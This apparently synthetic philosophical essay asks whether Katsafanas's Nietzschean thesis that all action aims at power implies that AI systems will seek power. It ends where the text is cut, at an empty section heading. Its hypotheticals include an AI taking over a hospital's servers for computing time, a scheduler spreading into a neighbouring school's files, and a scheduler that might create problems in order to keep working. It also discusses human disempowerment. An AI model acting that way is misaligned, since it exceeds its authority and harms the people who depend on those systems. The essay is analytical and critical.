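# Whether agency itself aims at power, and what that would imply for AI power-seeking

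## What does it mean to say that agency aims at power?

The power thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of action, that aiming at power is part of what makes something an action. On this view, a person who cooks a meal aims at both the meal and power. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote of a "will to power" in human life. Paul Katsafanas developed it into a theory of action and ethics in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), where he is more concerned with whether the theory is true than with whether Nietzsche held it.

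Researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI often predict that capable systems will seek power because power is useful whatever a system is trying to do. If the power thesis held for machines, a system would also seek power simply because it acts, whether or not power was useful to it.

### Goals and intelligence

An agent's final goals are the things it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help it achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses tax returns to show that a goal can be widespread without being anything like an urge. Almost nobody files a tax return for its own sake. People file because not filing brings trouble that gets in the way of what they do care about. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Humans mostly value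 their own survival for itself, but a machine might place no such value on survival and still protect itself for the sake of its work.

Bostrom's paper also states the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. His deliberately odd examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. Having such a goal would not show that a system was stupid. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not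 how hard it would be to give a system the goal one wants it to have.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two readings of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong reading, almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment, while on the weak reading, almost any pairing is possible in at least one environment.

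*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, when what a living thing learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This objection concerns evolved intelligence and does not obviously apply to systems with a different history. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the thesis and sets a stricter test, which requires critics to show that there are problems a system could not solve, or learn to solve, unless it already had some particular final goal. The power thesis is interesting partly because it might meet this test. If a system had to be an agent to solve hard problems, and had to aim at power to be an agent, then any system able to solve those problems would have power as a goal.

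Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many of the instrumental goals usually listed are ways of having power. However, it was mostly writers after Bostrom who made power itself central to the case for catastrophe.

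### Constitutive aims

Some activities have an aim that nobody can drop without dropping the activity. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, a short survey of the field, defines such a constitutive aim by two conditions. An activity constitutively aims at a goal if (i) every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and (ii) aiming at the goal is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. His example is chess, with checkmate as the aim. Someone who slides the pieces about with no thought of checkmate, perhaps to make a pretty pattern, isn't playing chess. Someone who does try for checkmate is playing, and the trying is part of what makes it play. (Katsafanas admits that this simplifies a little, since a player can also aim for a draw.)

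The two conditions require much more than that a feature be present whenever people act, though the difference is easy to miss. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, a critique of Katsafanas, gives the example of energy. Every action uses energy, but people do not generally act in order to use it, and using it is not what makes an event an action. Similarly, a proof that every action meets with some obstacle would not establish the power thesis. It would also have to show that the agent aims at the obstacle and that this aim helps make the event an action.

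Katsafanas thinks action has two constitutive aims. One is a kind of self-approval. People who deliberate aim to do things they approve of and would still approve of if they learned more about their own motives. The other aim is power, which he derives from a theory of human drives. Other philosophers agree that action has some constitutive feature but have proposed quite different ones. David Velleman proposes self-understanding, and Christine Korsgaard proposes a principle by which agents make themselves into unified selves.

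All three want a foundation for ethics. Constitutivism is the view that some reasons or norms follow from the constitutive features of action or agency. Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, describes it as a theory in two stages, a descriptive claim that all action has a certain aim and a normative claim that this aim gives agents reasons to do some things and not others. Katsafanas accepts that the first stage alone yields no reasons, so he adds a principle that he calls Success. Under this principle, if you aim at something, it is a standard of success for what you are doing, and you have a reason to pursue it. For example, a chess player who sees a forced mate has a reason to play it. She can escape that reason by quitting the game, but nobody can stop acting except by falling asleep or the like, so the reasons that come from action's own aim would apply to every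 agent.

The reasons that come from a constitutive aim would be pro tanto reasons, which have some weight but which other reasons can outweigh. In Huddleston's example, a series of carefully planned murders would offer a great deal of resistance to overcome, but Katsafanas's theory does not imply that anyone ought to commit them. He even grants that, in principle, these reasons could be weak and always outweighed.

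Much of the philosophical criticism falls on the second stage. David Enoch, whose objection Huddleston takes up, argues that the fact that you can't help doing something is no better a ground for saying you should do it than the fact that you do it. This dispute is largely irrelevant to a forecast about AI. To predict that a chess opponent will go after your king, you need to know that she aims at checkmate and plays well, but not whether she has a good reason to win. Likewise, if every agent does aim at power, a forecast can start from that fact even if Enoch is right. Bostrom takes the same approach. He considers only skill at finding means to ends because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that falls short of some richer standard of rationality could still be very powerful.

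The normative claim, that agents have reason to pursue power, could matter to a forecast of AI behavior in one way. A system might reflect on its reasons and change its conduct to fit them, so a system convinced that it had reason to pursue power would pursue it harder. Even then, the conviction would cause the change, whether or not it was true.

### What "power" can mean

Huddleston distinguishes three senses of "power", which can be illustrated by a town councillor who wants a footbridge that a rival faction opposes. Power as capacity is having the abilities, resources and options that let one achieve one's ends. The councillor has it before the first meeting because she has votes she can count on, a good grasp of procedure and a friend at the local newspaper, and she has it even when she isn't using it. Power as overcoming is meeting and overcoming resistance in the pursuit of an end.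 She has this when she answers the faction's objections and, after losing a vote, finds a cheaper design and wins the next one. Power as dominance is succeeding in imposing one's end and correctly feeling that one has done so. She has this on the day the bridge opens, but she would not if the national government had ordered the bridge all along, because her feeling of triumph would be an illusion. Despite its name, dominance does not require a defeated rival, so a gardener who has finally rid a flowerbed of bindweed has it too.

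If the faction gives in before the first meeting, the councillor keeps all her capacity and gets her bridge, but she has no resistance to overcome. Only someone who wanted power in the sense of overcoming resistance would mind. Huddleston credits a colleague with a more extreme case, a being that could bring about anything merely by wishing for it. This being would never meet resistance, so if power were nothing but overcoming, it would have no power, although most people would call it all-powerful.

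Katsafanas uses "power" to mean overcoming resistance, while writers on AI risk mostly use it to mean capacity. Joseph Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, holds that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". This is believable of capacity but plainly wrong about resistance, which usually stands between an agent and its objective. When the same writers describe the outcome they fear, in which humanity is disempowered, they have in mind capacity on a vast scale, or dominance over people.

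### The argument

The argument for extending the power thesis to AI can be stated in four premises. This reconstruction combines Katsafanas's claim about action with the worry about AI power-seeking. Neither he nor the writers on AI risk cited above put the argument in this form.

1. Every agent constitutively aims at power.
2. Capable AI systems will be agents in that sense.
3. The power they aim at is of a kind whose pursuit threatens people.
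4. The aim is strong enough to shape what they do.

Therefore, capable AI systems will seek threatening power whatever goals people give them.

The conclusion follows only if "agent" and "power" keep the same meanings throughout the argument, which is hard to ensure. Tarsney calls an AI system an agent, very roughly, if it has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model inside a program that turns a user's request into a plan and carries it out might qualify. Katsafanas's notion is richer. On Robertson's account, full-blown action for Katsafanas is behaviour that the agent aims to determine by reflective choice, and drives motivate all of it. A system could easily be an agent in Tarsney's sense but not in Katsafanas's. "Power" raises the same difficulty, because premise 1 is about overcoming, while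 premise 3 sounds most plausible if it means capacity or dominance over people.

Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. Katsafanas defends the claim that every action aims at power by requiring very little of an action for it to count. Robertson cites his example of a man loafing on the couch in front of a sitcom, who still meets some resistance because he has to hold himself up, follow the programme and ignore the pull of other things he might do. That may rescue premise 1, but an aim that loafing can satisfy threatens nobody. Katsafanas adds that actions can realise the aim to a greater or lesser degree, so a defender of the argument has to show that capable AI systems would seek a great deal of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar demand of the more familiar argument that AI systems would seek power because it is useful. On that view, defenders must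 show both that power would help AI systems with many of their goals and that the systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get it. An argument from a built-in aim at power would also have to show that AI systems would care this little.

Suppose, though, that all four premises held and that the aim at power were a final goal. The second supposition is not guaranteed, because a constitutive aim can be instrumental. A professional chess player, for example, can aim at checkmate purely for the prize money. But Katsafanas describes overcoming as something agents aim at in addition to their current goal, not as a step towards it.

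If agency aimed at power, the orthogonality thesis would need a limit. An AI could still count sand or make paperclips, but if it were an agent, that could not be its only final goal. Designers might well want a system with a final aversion to power, but its aims would conflict in everything it did. The limit would apply to the weak reading of the thesis as well as the strong one. The counterexamples in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* don't affect the weak reading because they depend on the system's surroundings, whereas an agent would have a constitutive aim in any surroundings. Since Bostrom says only "more or less" any goal, his defenders could treat power as one more exception, though it would be a large one.

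The consequence would be more serious for people trying to build safe systems. If AI systems seek power only because it is useful, a designer can still hope to find a final goal for which power is not worth the trouble. Those who worry about AI risk think such goals are hard to find, at least among goals that would make a system useful. If the aim at power came with agency itself, no choice of goal would remove it. The designer would instead have to make one of the later premises false, by building capable systems that are not agents in Katsafanas's sense, by steering the aim towards resistance that hurts nobody, as squash does for people, or by keeping the aim so weak that other goals reliably outweigh it.

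## Why think that every action aims at overcoming resistance?

The argument for extending the power thesis to AI starts from the premise that every agent constitutively aims at power, which few people would believe on first hearing. Katsafanas (2011) presented a version of this theory in *Deriving ethics from action* and defended it at length in his 2013 book. A reviewer of his later book, *The Nietzschean Self*, calls the premise a "rather incredible claim", and Katsafanas himself grants that it is counterintuitive to say that action has any constitutive aim at all. His argument concerns human beings and starts from a theory about what motivates them.

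### Power without domination

In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), Bernard Reginster reads Nietzsche's "will to power" as the desire to meet resistance and overcome it, although the phrase sounds like a wish to rule over other people. His reading fits part of the ordinary idea of power. Huddleston grants in *Normativity and the Will to Power* that real power seems to involve getting something that is hard to get. If a tennis player won a tournament because all her opponents withdrew, nobody would take the win as proof that she is a powerful player.

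Katsafanas builds on Reginster's idea. He defines willing power as "perpetually to seek to encounter and overcome resistance in the pursuit of some end" (quoted in Ariela Tubert's 2014 review of his book). Someone who wills power in this sense must also have another end, since without one nothing could count as resistance. And because the seeking is perpetual, it continues after they reach that end.

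But Reginster's book is about Nietzsche, and even if it reads him correctly, Nietzsche's account of action could still be false. Reginster himself criticized the 2013 book, as did Huddleston and Jorah Dannenberg, and Katsafanas answered all three in *Response to Bernard Reginster, Jorah Dannenberg, and Andrew Huddleston* (2016).

### From drives to resistance

Philosophers commonly explain an action by a belief and a desire. For example, someone goes to the fridge because they want a sandwich and believe there is one in it. Eating the sandwich ends the desire. Katsafanas accepts that people have desires for particular things, but he thinks they also have drives, which don't end in this way. A drive aims at a kind of activity, and its objects are whatever the person pursues in carrying on that activity. In Robertson's example, a creative drive aims at creative activity, and a painting or a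 piece of music gives the person an occasion for it. Katsafanas describes sex and aggression in the same way, as drives that need an object, though it matters little which one.

Achieving a drive's object doesn't end the drive. A painter finishes a picture and before long starts another. On Robertson's account, she satisfies the drive only while she is painting. This also explains why an angler might throw back every fish he catches, since he wants to be fishing rather than to have the fish. Tubert reports that Katsafanas finds a similar picture in Arthur Schopenhauer, an earlier German philosopher who also thought that all action shows a ceaseless striving. Schopenhauer concluded that life was futile because the striving constantly causes suffering, whereas Nietzsche thought that the striving gave life its value.

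One way to reconstruct why a motive of this kind would lead anyone to seek resistance is to suppose that the painter wants to be painting more than she wants to have a painting. If a picture appeared on the canvas the moment she thought of it, she would have nothing to do. The obstacles between the blank canvas and the picture give her something to do, such as a colour she can't mix or a hand that keeps coming out too large. So the drive disposes her towards pictures that she will have to work at, though she need not think of herself as looking for difficulty. Robertson explains that, for Katsafanas, an action can aim at power without the agent's knowing it, because the drives that produce the action have that aim. Will to power therefore describes the form that every action from a drive takes, rather than being another drive alongside hunger and creativity.

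Katsafanas then claims that all human action comes from drives. Following Nietzsche, he holds that drives generate desires. The person at the fridge did want a sandwich, but on his view that desire came from a drive to eat. If every desire comes from a drive in this way, then so does every human action. And if every action that comes from a drive aims at overcoming resistance, then power is an aim of everything people do.

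He also appeals to psychological research in which people seem most satisfied by activities that are challenging but not too hard for them. Leffler replies in *The Foundations of Agency* (2016) that this shows only that some activities satisfy people in this way, and that the satisfaction might come from fulfilling desires that are hard to fulfil. Leffler is right that the evidence falls well short of showing that every action aims at overcoming resistance. People may enjoy a challenge when they have one without looking for one in everything they do.

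The step from activity to resistance also looks weaker in cases other than painting. Hunger seems to have every feature of a drive. It comes back after each meal, it can take many different foods as its object, and, as Leffler notes in setting out the theory, it makes food look more appealing. Yet hungry people don't generally prefer nuts they have to shell. People can want to engage in an activity, and to engage in it again tomorrow, without wanting it to be difficult. The argument requires that people want difficulty, and the painter example makes that seem natural because many people enjoy painting partly for its difficulty.

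### Which resistance, and how much

Katsafanas limits the thesis to resistance related to what people are doing. Without that limit, it would absurdly imply that people have a motive to chop off their own limbs, since that would make almost everything harder. Robertson explains that related resistance is resistance the agent sees as a suitable occasion for that form of activity. For example, someone who likes hard crosswords wants tricky clues but not a leaking pen. The agent also seeks a suitable amount of resistance, which typically means goals that are challenging but within reach.

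This deals with the limbs and the leaking pen but not with easy activities, which seem to offer no resistance for the agent to want. Katsafanas answers by counting even very small resistances, as he does with the man loafing in front of a sitcom. He points out that loafing is still marginally more demanding than sleeping, which isn't an action. Robertson observes that, by this standard, any intentional activity aims at power.

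Alex Silk (2013), in a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, removes most of the remaining resistance from the example. In Silk's version, the man is lying down with his head at the perfect angle to the screen, so he no longer has to hold himself up. He is also happy for his eyes to close or his thoughts to wander if they start to, so he no longer has to keep his attention on the programme. Some tiny resistance may remain, but Silk doubts that the man aims at it, and says that Katsafanas needs to explain what it takes for an action to aim at something.

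It seems to me natural to call the remaining resistance a side effect of watching television.

 The man puts up with it, if he notices it at all, and he would lose nothing he cares about if it disappeared.

### An ordinary morning

Huddleston tests the restricted thesis against an ordinary day. He is extremely near-sighted, so he leaves his glasses in the same place every night to have them within reach in the morning. A child at Easter might enjoy a hunt, but he wants to avoid one. He doesn't hope to find the coffee machine broken so that he can have the challenge of fixing it. He reads *The Guardian*, which is harder to read than a tabloid, but he chooses it because he values how intelligently it presents the news. Later he may go to the gym and turn up the resistance on a rowing machine, or play squash, for which he wants an opponent at least near his own modest level.

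The thesis is true of the rowing machine and the squash game. A squash player whose opponent stops trying loses part of what he came for, whereas Huddleston loses nothing if his glasses turn out to be even closer than he expected. So we can ask of any action whether the agent would mind if the resistance vanished, and for a great many actions the agent would not.

Katsafanas could reply that the aim need not be conscious, so a person might have it without feeling any disappointment. This is possible, but it makes the thesis very hard to test. Huddleston points out that when he goes to the shop for milk, he knows he is after milk, and he asks how anyone could settle a disputed case if the aim at resistance is nothing like that. Someone who defends the thesis by appealing to a hidden aim needs a way to detect that aim without assuming the theory that predicts it.

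Huddleston's other example is sitting on a porch in the spring sunshine with a glass of iced tea. The drinker has to avoid dropping the glass, so there is some resistance, but she isn't drinking tea in order to overcome it. He compares this to a plane that has to go through clouds to reach its destination, even though the pilot isn't aiming at the clouds.

### A common aim might not make something an action

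Even if Huddleston is wrong about the tea, and every action does aim at overcoming resistance, it would not follow that this aim is constitutive of action. Huddleston thinks that constitutivists move too quickly from the claim that a feature is inescapable to the claim that it is constitutive. He gives the example of energy, which every action uses, though using energy is not constitutive of action.

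Huddleston also has a reply to the objection that energy use is only a fact about the physical world, whereas the connection between action and power is part of the idea of action. One of his examples is that every triangle necessarily has three, four or five sides, because it has three, but having three, four or five sides is not what makes it a triangle.

He also offers a much simpler account of what makes something an action. On this account, an action is behaviour that aims at some goal or other, which the agent represents at some level and is guided by. This gives sensible results in easy cases. Cats and dogs act, but plants don't when they turn towards the sun, and neither does a chair with a massage function. Huddleston lists complex computers among the borderline cases. The woman on the porch has the goal of drinking her tea, and that seems enough to make her drinking an action, so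 Katsafanas has to explain why it isn't enough.

Katsafanas's own description of the argument makes this difficult. He rests his claim about activity on "a fact about human motivation", namely that people have drives as well as desires. But that fact could have been different. Huddleston asks us to imagine beings who pursue goals, represent those goals and let them guide their behaviour, but who never seek resistance. Katsafanas would have to say either that such beings are impossible or that they never act, and Huddleston finds both answers very implausible.

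Katsafanas could use "action" as a technical term for behaviour that comes from drives. The imagined beings would then not be counterexamples to the thesis, since what they do would not count as action. But Enoch's criticism of constitutivism applies here, because the beings would still be doing something very like acting, and it is unclear why anyone should care about the difference. The technical definition would not help forecasters either. It makes the premise easier to defend by making it cover fewer agents, and it leaves open whether a machine with goals but no drives would be one of them.

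Katsafanas writes that a constitutivist argument that starts from a controversial theory of action can only be as powerful as the case for that theory. He criticises Velleman and Korsgaard for starting from accounts that look minimal but turn out to be substantial. By the same standard, the case for the power thesis can't be stronger than the case for his own theory of drives.

### Small actions inside larger ones

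Katsafanas has another reply to everyday counterexamples, such as moving a pen across a page, which doesn't look like a search for difficulty. People usually move a pen as part of some larger action, such as writing a paper, and many want the intellectual challenge of writing one. Leffler explains that Katsafanas counts a smaller action as part of a larger one when the two have a common causal history. If both come from the same drive, the smaller action may share the aim of the larger one.

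The reply can also cover Huddleston's morning. He needs his glasses to see and coffee to function, and resting today may let him do more tomorrow. Huddleston is willing to suppose that these actions are parts of larger ones that aim at power. But that power would often be capacity, since being able to see is an ability and doesn't require resistance. And the more steps there are between fetching the glasses and some later struggle, the less likely it is that fetching them counts as an action because it aims at that struggle.

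Silk objects to the principle that the reply depends on, which he calls the aims transfer principle. It holds that if a larger action aims at power, then so does every smaller action within it. Silk applies it to the largest action of all, living one's life. Plausibly, everyone must aim at overcoming some resistance at some point in life. By the principle, every action would then aim at power, and no one would need a theory of drives or have to examine any particular action to show it. Silk thinks this is too easy, and that the principle may make the thesis trivial.

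The principle would also wrongly imply that every action aims at comfort, even running the last mile of a marathon, because nearly everyone aims at comfort at some point in life. It also fails in some simpler cases. A climber who wants a hard route up a rock face may take a cable car to the bottom of it. The ride is part of an outing that aims at resistance, but its purpose within that outing is to remove resistance, by sparing her a long walk and saving her strength.

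Katsafanas could give up the general principle and say that aims transfer only in some cases. That would be reasonable, but he would then need to show that each apparent counterexample is one of those cases. Huddleston compares the alternative to the way undergraduates sometimes defend the view that everyone is always selfish. With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe any action to fit a favoured motive. Anyone who does this needs to show that the new description explains the action better than the obvious one.

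### Desires instead of drives

Leffler thinks that the obvious description of an action is usually the best one. Almost everyone, including Katsafanas, accepts that desires explain at least some actions. If desires can explain the rest, there is no need to add drives. Leffler doubts that there is a drive that takes academic writing as its object, and suggests that he wrote his own article just because he wanted to. The same goes for watching television, where any resistance seems to him "at best an annoying distraction". He adds that resistance is present in many events that are not actions, such as a shelf holding a book up against gravity, so finding resistance in an event doesn't show what anyone was aiming at.

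The appeal to simplicity is not decisive. Leffler suggests that his desire to watch Tottenham Hotspur play football might come from his circumstances together with some disposition to generate desires. Katsafanas could say that a standing disposition to generate desires is much of what he means by a drive. Leffler also concedes that there may be something drive-like behind hunger. The two accounts of where desires come from may therefore be closer than they look. But even if all desires come from drives, it does not follow that all drives lead people to seek resistance. Leffler could accept that a drive produced his desire to watch the match and still deny that he wanted the match to be hard to watch.

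Leffler also sketches a rival form of constitutivism that doesn't involve power. It follows the tradition of David Hume in explaining action by beliefs and desires, so an event counts as an action only if it involves a suitably related belief and desire. What a person has reason to do then depends on what an ideally rational version of that person would want. Leffler draws on the philosopher Michael Smith, who argues that any ideally rational agent would have dominant desires to support the use of its own and other agents' rational capacities, and not to interfere with them.

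On this view, reasons could still come from the nature of agency, as Katsafanas wants, and they could still differ in strength, because desires do. Leffler presents the view as an outline and doesn't claim to have shown that it is the best theory overall. If Smith is right, ideal rationality would bring a concern not to interfere with others, which is very different from an aim at power. But Smith's argument would not predict what actual agents do, since most of them are not ideally rational. The sketch matters here mainly because it lets someone agree with Katsafanas that agency has constitutive features, and even that these give everyone reasons, without agreeing that one of them is an aim at power.

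### What remains of the thesis

After 2013, Katsafanas gave more of his attention to Nietzsche. *The Nietzschean Self* (2016) deals with questions of interpretation and leaves aside debates with other constitutivists. In *Replies*, Richardson (2021) answers comments by Katsafanas and two others on his own book, *Nietzsche's Values*. He takes Katsafanas's comments to be about the metaethics (the account of what values are and where they come from) that the book attributes to Nietzsche.

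The replies in the 2013 book therefore don't answer the objections about glasses, iced tea and pens. Counting tiny resistances makes the universal claim nearly empty, and treating small actions as parts of larger ones relies on a principle that is either trivial or false.

However, Huddleston thinks Nietzsche was right about a good deal. With some goals, people want resistance as well as the goal itself, a surprising fact that helps to explain why they play squash and work on philosophical puzzles. Huddleston also believes that a desire for power, in one sense or another, motivates far more human actions than people have generally thought, including some that seem unrelated to power and some that are puzzling or perverse until one sees the motive.

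This is a claim about human psychology, and it could be true to a greater or lesser extent. Researchers could study which activities people want to be difficult, how much ease they would turn down, and whether some people care about this more than others. But the argument about AI needs a premise about every agent, and this claim covers only many human actions. The concept of action doesn't show that other kinds of agents would also want resistance, so evidence for that would have to come from how those agents work.

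## Would the argument hold for a machine?

Katsafanas argues from a fact about human motivation, so even if every step of his argument worked, it would cover only agents with drives. Premise 2 of the argument about AI is that capable AI systems will be agents in the sense his theory requires. Showing that they will have goals is not enough to establish this.

Constitutivists often call the aim of action inescapable. In *Normativity and the Will to Power*, Huddleston asks whether this is a psychological hypothesis about how humans, and perhaps other sophisticated animals, happen to be made, or a conceptual claim that nothing without the aim could count as an action. The psychological hypothesis could be true without applying to machines. The conceptual claim would apply to any machine that acts, but findings about human motives could not establish it. Huddleston suspects that Katsafanas means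 the psychological hypothesis, because Katsafanas wants a theory grounded in actual human psychology.

Patterns that hold among animals may not hold among artefacts. Every species with kidneys also has a heart, and Huddleston grants that there may be an important biological explanation for this. But an engineer could build a device to clean blood without giving it a heart, though it would probably need a pump. Similarly, drives might accompany action in all animals but be absent from software that acts.

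### Thin and thick agents

Whether AI systems act depends on what an action requires. Under Huddleston's Action-Minimalism, to act, an agent need only represent a goal to itself and be guided by it. Huddleston leaves open whether complex computers qualify.

A thermostat switches the boiler on when a room cools, but it is a stretch to say that it represents a warm room to itself. A program that plans delivery routes comes closer, because it stores a description of the state it has to bring about, in which every parcel has arrived. It compares possible routes with that description and picks a new one when a road closes. Some philosophers would require more before calling this representation. But if the program does meet Huddleston's conditions, it does so without anything like a drive.

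An account this thin does support one constitutive aim. Katsafanas thinks the best candidate for a constitutive feature of agency is the instrumental principle, which tells agents to take the means to their ends. He derives it as follows:

1. Something an agent does is an action if and only if the agent aims, in doing it, to bring about some end.
2. An agent aims to bring about an end if and only if it aims to take some of the necessary and available means to that end.
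3. Therefore, something an agent does is an action if and only if the agent aims, in doing it, to take some of the necessary and available means to its end.

Neither premise mentions drives or human beings, so the conclusion would apply to the route planner. But aiming to take the means to one's ends is different from aiming to overcome resistance. The planner can use a blocked road once it reopens, but nothing in the derivation would make it prefer the road with the landslide. The familiar worry about AI requires only that an agent aim to take the means to its ends, since power is a means to many ends.

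On a thick account like Katsafanas's, an action has to come from drives and also involve his other constitutive aim, stable self-approval. If drives lead agents to seek resistance, an aim at power might follow. But on this account the route planner is not an agent, and a far more capable successor need not be one either, because better maps and longer plans would make it better at delivering parcels without giving it a drive to deliver them.

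Premise 2 is therefore plausible on the thin account, but no aim at power follows from that account. Such an aim might follow from the thick account, though Premise 2 is then doubtful. Huddleston cites Evan Tiffany for a similar complaint about constitutivism in general, which is that something could apparently act without the features of agency that might support rich conclusions about what people should do.

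A defender could try to show that thin agency always involves drives. By Katsafanas's own standards this would be a great achievement, because it would derive the aim at power from an account of action that nearly everyone accepts. But his derivation adds drives as a further fact. A more modest defense would replace premise 2 with the claim that some capable AI systems will have drives. This could well be true, but it is a claim about how particular systems will turn out, which the nature of agency can't establish.

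### Agents and shmagents

A defender might instead insist that a system without an aim at power doesn't really act, however much it gets done. On this view, the system would be what David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, Shmagency*, calls a "shmagent", a nonagent that is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever feature the constitutivist considers essential to agency. Enoch calls the things a shmagent does "shmactions".

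Enoch was attacking the attempt to ground ethics in agency. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) explains his objection with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing your rook may be the correct chess move, but you should leave the building. What counts as a good move matters to you only if you have a reason to play. Enoch argues that the aim of agency likewise has authority over you only if you have a reason to be an agent. His sceptic accepts everything the constitutivist claims about what agency involves and replies that he is happy being a shmagent. The constitutivist can then tell him only what he would have reason to do if he had a reason to be an agent.

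Many constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) quotes Korsgaard's version, in which someone who resolutely stands still has chosen to stand still and so has acted. Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he rejects this reply because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. He compares agency to his office. He has to do something in it, such as standing up, before he can leave, but he can still leave. He replies instead that asking for reasons only makes sense from an agent's point of view, so a shmagent can't meaningfully ask the constitutivist for any.

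Another reply, in *Agency as Normative Kind*, uses Katsafanas's distinction between aims that originate reasons and aims that only transfer them. If the aim of chess originates reasons, playing gives you a reason to seek checkmate. If it only transfers them, you have a reason to seek checkmate only if you already had a reason to play. Enoch's objection assumes that the aim of agency only transfers reasons. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

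Like the rest of the dispute about reasons, these replies make no difference to a forecast of what a machine will do. Silverstein may be right that a shmagent can't intelligibly ask why it should be an agent, but a machine can keep running without asking. Suppose a system takes over a hospital's servers to get more computing time for a calculation. The hospital loses its servers even if the system has no drives and so, on the thick account, has only shmacted.

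Calling the system a shmagent rules out only the prediction that it will seek resistance simply because it acts. Predictions based on its goals and how well it plans still stand. A forecaster would also learn nothing new from calling the system an agent. On the thick account, she could apply that label only after finding out that the system aims at power, which would already give her the prediction.

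### Aims that engineers can change

Engineers can change what a machine aims at by retraining it or rewriting its instructions, so one might doubt that any of its aims could be constitutive. Huddleston raises the same doubt about people with a story in which powerful, misguided economists spray a potion into the atmosphere that alters everyone's brain. From then on, people strive in everything they do to maximise utility, that is, to satisfy their personal preferences as fully as possible, even when this leaves them with less power. Huddleston uses the story to argue against the normative half of constitutivism. The new aim would be just as inescapable as the old one, but it is hard to believe that the potion would change our most important reasons.

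The story also counts against the descriptive half. After the spraying, people would still cook, vote and phone their mothers. If they aimed at power before the spraying but not after it, they would be acting both times, so aiming at power was never part of what made their behaviour action. Someone might object that the new aim isn't truly inescapable, since another potion could remove it. Huddleston replies that a potion could presumably have removed the old aim too, if that aim was an empirical fact about human psychology.

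However, an aim may be constitutive even if someone can remove it. If a hypnotist made a chess player lose all interest in checkmate, checkmate would still be the constitutive aim of chess, and she would simply have stopped playing. The relevant evidence is how a system behaves after engineers remove its aim at power. If it then did nothing purposive, that would be some evidence for the power thesis. If it still chose routes and avoided closed roads, it would satisfy Action-Minimalism without the aim. Huddleston had to ask his readers to imagine beings who pursue goals and never seek resistance, but engineers may be able to build one.

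A sufficiently advanced system might also change its own aims. In *Nietzschean Hyperagents*, a chapter in Schussler's collection on Nietzsche and posthumanism, David Roden describes a "hyperagent", a hypothetical being that has an excellent model of its own make-up and can alter any part of it, including every feature that makes it an agent. He argues that it could not reliably predict what it would think or want after an alteration. Even if mental states depend on physical ones, there may be no strict laws connecting the two, so it could know its future circuitry without knowing its future desires. Repeated alterations might leave it with more agency, less, none, or something too strange for humans to recognise as agency.

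One objection is that such a being would soon wreck itself, because it could never check enough possible alterations to find the safe ones. Just 60 parts can be arranged in 60 positions in more ways than there are atoms in the universe. Roden answers that the being might not have to check alterations one by one. People keep their beliefs fairly coherent, although they couldn't check every combination of beliefs either.

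Roden's argument that the hyperagent couldn't predict its own desires is less convincing. Even without strict laws, it could experiment, for instance by altering a copy of itself and watching what the copy did. But if hyperagents are possible, an aim at power would be no more permanent in them than any other aim. Katsafanas thinks that a fully coherent agent must either approve of the constitutive aim or deplore action as such. A hyperagent that deplored the aim could delete it. Katsafanas would then have to say that it had stopped acting, even if it carried out everything else it had planned.

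### Two schedulers

Suppose a school uses an AI agent to draw up its autumn timetable. There is one chemistry lab, the only Spanish teacher works on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and the orchestra has been promised Wednesday afternoons. The agent moves lessons around until nobody has to be in two places at once, reports that the timetable is finished, and stops.

This halting scheduler overcomes plenty of resistance, but it has none of the features of a drive. It aims at a finished timetable rather than at a kind of activity. The school gave it that object, and it doesn't look for another after finishing. If a teacher had given it a timetable without clashes at the start, it would have checked it and halted at once.

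Suppose the school installs a different agent, which finishes the timetable and then looks for others to repair. It finds clashes in the exam schedule, then in the minibus rota, then in the files of a neighbouring school on the same network. This looks like a drive, because the scheduler finds its own objects and reaching one doesn't end its activity. But it might just have a very broad final goal, such as having as few clashes as possible anywhere, and carry on only because clashes remain.

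One way to test whether a scheduler aims at fewer clashes or at repairing them is to offer it a program that would instantly and permanently remove every clash in every timetable. A scheduler that aims at fewer clashes would run the program. One that aims at repairing them would have a motive to refuse, because the program would leave it nothing to do, and perhaps to create new clashes if anyone else ran it.

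| | Halting scheduler | Restless scheduler that aims at fewer clashes | Restless scheduler that aims at repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it aim at a kind of activity? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it find its own objects? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it carry on after reaching an object? | No | Yes, while clashes remain | Yes |
| Would it accept an instant solution? | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the scheduler that aims at repairing has all the features of a drive, and even that one doesn't necessarily aim at power in Katsafanas's sense. It needs something to repair, but a supply of trivial clashes, each quickly fixed, might be enough for its aim. We could conclude that it seeks resistance only if it chose harder repairs over easy ones when nothing else depended on the choice.

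All three schedulers could be agents according to Action-Minimalism. The neighbouring school would have reason to complain about either of the restless schedulers, whether or not that scheduler had a drive.

### Drives in present systems

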